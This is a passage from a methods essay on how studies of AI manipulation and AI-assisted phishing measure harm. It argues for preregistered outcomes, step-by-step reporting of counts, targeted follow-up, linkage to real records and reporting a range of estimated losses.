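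We don't yet have enough evidence from outside experiments to link a small donation to serious harm. People have tried to use AI to change political views and steal money, but there is little systematic evidence on how common successful AI manipulation is, or whether it works better than manipulation by humans. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run on their own systems found little sign that people shared the material widely. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

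These figures are surrogates too. Someone can believe a post without sharing it, and a convincing AI-written post may never be flagged or recognised as AI. Manipulation may be harder in real life than in an experiment, because reaching people costs money, they hear competing views, and they have more to lose by being wrong. It may also be easier, because someone can talk to the same AI for months.

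### Making early outcomes more useful

Researchers are less likely to pick a favorable result if they name their main outcome before collecting data. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of three domains. If an AI had no effect on any of them and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The researchers adjusted their tests for this, but a reader who sees only one of the results can't make that adjustment.

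An outcome named in advance can still be a poor surrogate, so researchers should also state in the plan which harm it stands in for and what evidence connects the two. *SPIRIT-Surrogate* was written for medical trials, but researchers running a phishing study could include the same information in two sentences. If the only link between a click and a loss is that the click must come first, they should tell readers that.

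Reporting the count at every step is the easiest remedy and probably the one that would help most. A phishing study should report how many emails were sent, delivered, opened, clicked and reported, and how many people entered data, separately for each group and each lure. Readers could then choose their own denominator and compare conversion rates between groups. A persuasion study could report how many people it invited and how many started, finished, changed sides, acted and answered the follow-up. Most researchers already have these figures, so publishing them takes little work beyond protecting people's privacy.

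Counts don't include what happens after a study stops. Researchers can follow a smaller, randomly chosen group for longer and spend more on keeping in touch with them. If 10,000 people take part in an advice study, the researchers might interview 500 of them six months later. Reaching 450 of those 500 would usually be more informative than getting 3,700 replies from the full 10,000, because people who choose to reply may differ from those who don't.

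A small follow-up works well for common outcomes, such as whether people still agree with a decision, but badly for rare harms. If none of 450 people has suffered a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or 70 people among the original 10,000. Researchers can get a better estimate by following more of the people who did what the AI suggested, as long as they adjust the results for oversampling that group. Follow-up is also of little use after simulated phishing, because a harmless message causes no loss.

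For rare losses, linking a trial to existing records is more promising. An organisation could randomly assign staff to different training and then compare the number of real account break-ins in each group. With participants' consent, researchers could also use bank or medical records. Oest and colleagues showed that a company can connect visits to phishing pages with later fraud, though they did not randomly assign people to groups.

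Records make it easier to study large numbers of people, but they don't reduce the numbers needed. Detecting a fall in the loss rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 94,000 people across both groups, nearly five times the 19,789 employees in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues. Records also miss losses that nobody noticed or that happened at another bank. Researchers should ask for consent before assigning people to groups, so that the training can't affect who agrees. The people who agree may still be more careful than those who refuse, in which case the study would underestimate the loss rate in the wider population.

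When nobody can measure the last steps, a study should give a range for them instead of a single guess, as Heiding and colleagues did with their low, median and high conversion rates. Suppose that 4% of recipients submit a password. If between 20% and 80% of those passwords open an account, and between 2% and 20% of opened accounts lead to a loss, the chance of a loss per recipient is:

lowest: 0.04 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.016%

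highest: 0.04 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.64%

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, so a more precise submission rate would barely help. The next study should measure what happens after people submit their passwords.

Researchers can sometimes tell which of two messages will cause more losses without knowing how often a submitted password leads to a loss. The invented messages A and B had submission rates of 2% and 4%, so B will cause more losses unless A's passwords are at least twice as likely to lead to a loss. A study can report this threshold, and a security team can then judge whether a twofold difference is plausible.
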